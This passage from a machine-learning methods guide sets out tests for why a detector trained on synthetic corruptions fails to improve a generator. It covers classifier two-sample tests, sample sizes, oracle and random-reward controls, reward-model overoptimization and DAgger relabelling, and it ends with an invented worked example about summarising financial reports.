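3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test examples.
5. Compare that accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing.

If the two sets come from the same source, the classifier's accuracy has a standard error of 1/(2√n) on n test examples. With 100 examples this is 5 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 58% would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. A small difference is easy to miss. If the classifier's true accuracy is 60%, the test has a 64% chance of detecting the difference with 100 test examples and an 89% chance with 200.

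Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried the method on machine-learning conference papers. With about 200 papers for testing, it distinguished papers on Bayesian methods from papers on deep learning in practically every trial. When both sets contained Bayesian papers, it indicated a difference in only 0.2% of trials.

Accuracy near 50% on a large test counts against distribution shift, a coverage gap and telltale traces, since each requires a difference between the sets. High accuracy is harder to interpret because the difference may not affect the detector. In Odunlami and colleagues' experiment, a classifier could behave very differently on real and generated images, but models trained in the ordinary way on generated images still tended to do better on real images when they did better on generated ones.

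The examples that the classifier labels most confidently can help to explain how the corruptions differ from the generator's errors. If it recognises corruptions by their length or punctuation, the corruptions contain telltale traces. If it recognises the generator's errors because they combine facts in a way that no corruption does, the corruptions have a coverage gap.

A test can also fail to find a difference because it has too little data. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check citations, compared real-world fake references with synthetic ones by title length, number of authors and year. It found no significant difference for six of nine error types. But it had only about 5 to 20 real-world examples of each type, and it warns that this result does not show the two kinds are equivalent.

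### 4. Hide the source from the detector

A detector of factual errors should need the source text to find them. If it still does well on corruptions without the source, as one did on FactCC's examples, it may be relying on traces left by the corruption process.

Some clues that do not depend on the source are still useful. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) hid the question from a step checker that was choosing among 16 solutions to each mathematics problem. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 64.4% without the checker, 66.5% with it, and 66.1% with the checker but with the question hidden. Most of the gain remained without the question, perhaps because a solution often repeats the question's important facts. The checker did respond to the question when it was included, since changing the question's numbers altered the scores considerably.

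The developer should test the detector, with the source withheld, on both artificial corruptions and the generator's own errors. If the detector relies on telltale traces of the corruption process, it should do well on the corruptions and close to chance on the generator's errors. If it does well on both, it is using clues that also work on the errors it will meet in use.

Coherence detectors have no source to hide, so for them the developer can check for false alarms on harmless edits instead.

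### How many outputs a comparison needs

The remaining tests compare the quality of outputs, which takes far more data. Suppose 70% of a generator's outputs are good without guidance and 74% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, a comparison of two separate samples needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.74 × 0.26) / 0.04² ≈ 2,000

outputs in each group. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With 200 outputs in each group, the chance of detecting the improvement is only about 14%. A report that guidance made no significant difference may therefore mean only that the sample was too small. On HumanEval's 164 problems, a comparison of this kind can reliably detect only differences of about 14 points.

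Using the same prompts in both groups makes the comparison more precise. Miller recommends calculating the difference on each prompt and then averaging, because some prompts are hard for any system. If guidance repairs the output on 8% of prompts and spoils it on 4%, about 580 prompts are enough to detect the four-point gain.

Sampling several answers to each prompt also helps. In Miller's example with 198 questions, taking ten answers per question from each model instead of one reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that randomness in a model's answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging over answers can reveal much smaller differences.

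### 5. Retrain on the generator's own errors

The most direct way to test whether the training data is the problem is to train one detector on corrupted text and another on the generator's own errors, then use each to guide the same generator. Both detectors need the same number of examples, amount of training and guidance procedure. They should also flag the same share of text, because flagging more words gives the generator more chances to improve. If the method also trains the generator, the comparison with the detector trained on corrupted text matters even more. Yao's study lacked this comparison, so extra training could explain its gain.

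If the detector trained on real errors improves the output much more than the one trained on corruptions, the corruptions were the problem. If neither helps, the cause probably lies elsewhere. It is also worth training a third detector on as many corruptions as possible, since they are easy to produce. A million corruptions might be more useful than a thousand real errors, even if the detector learns less from each one.

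It is also worth training detectors on mixtures of corrupted text and the generator's own outputs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* compares five reward models that differ in how much of their training data came from the generator they would guide. The rest of the data was other models' outputs, not corrupted text.

| Share of training prompts with the generator's own outputs | Accuracy on the generator's outputs | Accuracy on other models' outputs |
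|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |

A benchmark of other models' outputs would favour the reward model in the top row, which was the worst at judging the generator it had to guide. The reward model trained with 75% of the generator's own outputs was nearly as accurate on that generator as the one in the bottom row, and much more accurate on other text.

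### 6. Guide with true labels

If oracle guidance brings little improvement, as with LLaDA's Sudoku puzzles, the detector is not the bottleneck. This test is easy enough to run first when a program can check the answers.

A large gain from using true labels shows that better detection could help, but not that any realistic detector would produce the same gain. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) had GPT-3.5 revise its answers to reasoning questions. On one benchmark, accuracy was 75.8% before revision. It rose to 89.7% when the system used true labels to decide when to stop revising, but fell to 38.1% after one round when the model had to judge its own answers.

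True labels can also make guidance look too good. If a system may keep changing its answer to a multiple-choice question until it matches the label, it can find the answer by elimination. A system guided by the oracle should therefore get the same number of attempts as one guided by the detector, and only the kind of feedback the detector would give, such as which words are wrong.

With best-of-N, a perfectly accurate detector is always the best, because only the ranking matters. In reinforcement learning, the size of the differences between scores matters too. Training raises the probability of outputs that score above average, so if the likely outputs have nearly the same score, the generator has little to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures this by reward variance, the spread of scores over the outputs that the generator tends to write.

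For example, one reward model might score a good answer 0.51 and a bad one 0.49, while another scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both models rank the answers the same way, but the first gives a much weaker signal. The paper proves that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward variance. If the variance falls to a thousandth of its original value, this minimum time rises about tenfold.

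To test the theory, the researchers trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and used a strong reward model, ArmoRM, to stand in for true quality. They made one reward model that ranked every pair of outputs correctly but gave them nearly equal scores. It improved the language model much more slowly than reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's outputs correctly. In the first couple of passes through the data, training with one of these imperfect reward models worked better than training with ArmoRM. With longer training, imperfect reward models stop helping sooner than more accurate ones and can make the output worse.

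Errors in a reward model can also be useful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* gives an example in which the best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. If the generator rarely writes the best output at first, training on the true rewards moves it towards the mediocre one, where it can stay for a long time. Wrongly scoring the mediocre output at −1 avoids this delay.

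The generator may therefore still be able to improve even if reinforcement learning with true labels gives disappointing results. The developer should also try true labels with best-of-N, or check whether the rewards differ enough for the generator to learn from them.

### 7. Intervene at random

Guidance can help just by giving the generator more attempts. Random remasking is one control for this. More generally, the developer can shuffle the detector's scores among the words or outputs, so the system intervenes just as often but without information about where the errors are. The detector's own contribution is the difference between the results with real and shuffled scores.

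For best-of-N, choosing an output at random is no better than generating only one, so a more useful comparison is a method that uses the same N outputs without the detector, such as majority voting.

Even random guidance can improve a model. *Checking the Checkers* describes experiments in which reinforcement learning with random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points. True rewards raised it by 29.1 points, so the information in them added only 7.7. Random rewards improved the results of Llama and OLMo2 models only slightly or made them worse.

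One possible explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test. When given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, which Qwen could not have memorised. True rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards produced small and unstable gains at best. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but without the random-reward group, the whole gain on MATH-500 would have seemed to come from the rewards.

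If the detector does no better than random intervention while true labels help a lot, the detector is the problem. If the detector, random intervention and true labels all make little difference, the problem is probably the generator or the guidance method.

### 8. Vary the strength of guidance

If search pressure is the cause, weak guidance should help and strong guidance should do harm. To test this, the developer can try several values of N, or of the weight on the detector's score, and judge the outputs by a measure that the detector does not influence.

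*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gave the standard account of this effect in 2022. The researchers used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then measured what happened to the large model's score, called the gold score, as they selected outputs by a small model's score. For best-of-N, they measured the amount of search by

d = √[log N − (N − 1)/N]

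which is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected outputs and the generator's ordinary ones. The gain in gold score closely followed

gain = d(α − βd)

where α reflects the initial benefit of selection and β how quickly it fades. The gain is greatest at d = α/(2β) and then declines. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best N is about 150. N = 4 gives a gain of 0.64, and N = 60,000 gives almost the same, 0.66. The small models had learned from the generator's own outputs, so this problem is not limited to detectors trained on corruptions.

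Aouad and colleagues recently added the amount of training data to this account. If a reward model learns from M comparisons and the search moves the outputs by a KL divergence of K, the largest attainable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

so beyond a certain point, more search is useless without more data. They tested this with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and values of N up to 8,192. The predicted dependence on M fitted the best gains closely, including for reinforcement learning in an idealised form. Data helps slowly, however. In the simplest version of the formula, 500 times as many comparisons raise the largest gain by only about 40%.

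*From Curiosity to Caution* attributes the decline to outputs that are unfamiliar to the reward model. With its remedy, which is more caution about such outputs during selection, quality continued to rise with N.

The detector's own score cannot reveal over-optimisation. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same generator with two reward models that had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both cases, but on separate tests one version of the generator kept improving and the other got much worse.

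If the cause is distribution shift, coverage gaps or telltale traces, the detector should usually help little even when it chooses among only N = 2 or 4 outputs. A clear gain at small N that disappears at large N suggests search pressure. Drawing one large set of outputs for each prompt saves generation time, because smaller values of N can use subsets of it.

### 9. Relabel after guidance

Guidance changes which errors remain. In the earlier coverage-gap example, if training the generator against the detector removed all the familiar errors, the detector's recall would fall from 23% to 5% without any change to the detector.

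Robotics has a similar problem. A system that learns to drive by copying an expert trains mostly on situations that the expert gets into. A small mistake may take it near the edge of the road, where it has no examples to copy, so it makes more mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that a system with an error rate of ε in the expert's situations can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps. With a 1% error rate over 20 steps, that is up to four mistakes, compared with 0.2 if mistakes did not lead to others.

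Their solution, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), repeats four steps:

1. Let the current system act, so that it gets into situations of its own making.
2. Have the expert give the right action for each situation.
3. Add these examples to all the earlier ones.
4. Train a new system on the whole collection.

After the last round, the developer keeps the version that does best on a validation test. Ross and colleagues prove that if some system can fit the collected examples well, enough rounds will produce a version that also does well in the situations its own actions lead to. In their experiments, DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros.

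For a detector, the equivalent is to label outputs from the guided generator, add them to the training data, retrain the detector and guide the generator again. The proof covers a system that imitates an expert, so it does not guarantee that this works for a detector. If the first round of guidance helps, further training against the same detector does not, and retraining the detector on new labels restores the gain, then guidance itself caused the distribution shift. This test takes the most work because every round needs new labels.

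### What each explanation predicts

The table shows the result to expect when only one explanation applies. "Low" and "high" recall are relative to held-out corruptions.

| Test | Distribution shift | Coverage gap | Telltale traces | Search pressure | Generator or guidance method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on the generator's errors | Low | Low | Low | High | High |
| Recall by type | Low for most types | Low only for missing types | Low for most types | High for most types | High for most types |
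| Corruptions planted in the generator's text | Often missed | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Telling corruptions from real errors | Easy | Easy, by kind of error | Easy, by surface features | May be hard | May be hard |
| Detector without the source | Poor on corruptions | Poor on corruptions | Good on corruptions, poor on real errors | Poor on corruptions | Poor on corruptions |
| Retraining on real errors | Output improves | Output improves | Output improves | Helps, but strong search may still do harm | Little change |
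| True labels | Large gain | Large gain | Large gain | Large gain | Little gain |
| Detector against random intervention | Little difference | Little difference | Little difference | Detector better when guidance is weak | Little difference |
| Stronger guidance | Little gain at any strength | Little gain at any strength | Little gain at any strength | Gain, then decline | Little gain at any strength |
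| Relabelling after guidance | Restores the gain if guidance caused the shift | Helps if it adds missing types | Helps if real errors replace corruptions | May delay the decline | Little change |

### An invented example

The following example is invented. A company uses a language model to summarise financial reports, and 30% of the summaries contain an error. Its detector, trained on swapped names and numbers, catches 95% of held-out corruptions and wrongly flags 5% of error-free summaries. When the company uses the detector to choose the best of four summaries for each of 200 reports, 71% of the chosen summaries are error-free, compared with 70% without the detector.

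The company labels 200 ordinary summaries. The detector flags 14 of the 60 faulty ones (23% recall) and 7 of the 140 sound ones (still a 5% false-alarm rate). Search pressure and the generator cannot fully explain the failure, because the detector misses most errors before any search begins.

Of the 60 errors, 12 are wrong names or numbers, and the detector catches 11 of them. It catches 3 of the other 48, most of which combine two true statements into a false one, such as blaming a fall in profit on a factory closure that happened later. When the company swaps names in 100 correct summaries, the detector finds 93, so the summaries' style does not explain the misses.

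A classifier can tell corruptions from real errors 88% of the time, and it is most confident about the false combinations. Without the source report, the detector's accuracy on corruptions falls from 95% to 58%, so it can rely only a little on traces that the corruption process leaves in the text. All the evidence so far suggests that the corruptions don't cover some kinds of real error.

The company now labels enough summaries to collect 1,000 real errors. It trains one detector on these errors and another on 1,000 corruptions, and uses the same sound summaries to train both. Each detector then chooses the best of four summaries for each of the same 2,000 reports. Of the summaries chosen by the detector trained on corruptions, 71% are sound, as before, compared with 78% for the detector trained on real errors.

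People label all four candidates for 500 of the reports, and 85% of these reports have at least one sound summary. Choosing by the true labels would therefore add about seven more points, but the other 15% of reports have no sound candidate to choose. Choosing at random gives a sound summary for 70%, as expected.

With the new detector, the share of sound summaries rises to 80% when it chooses from 16, then falls to 76% when it chooses from 64, although the detector's score keeps rising. The company has it choose from 16. It labels 200 of the chosen summaries and finds 40 errors, many of them profit figures missing the words "before tax". The new detector flags only 4 of the 40, so the company adds all 40 to the training data before the next round.
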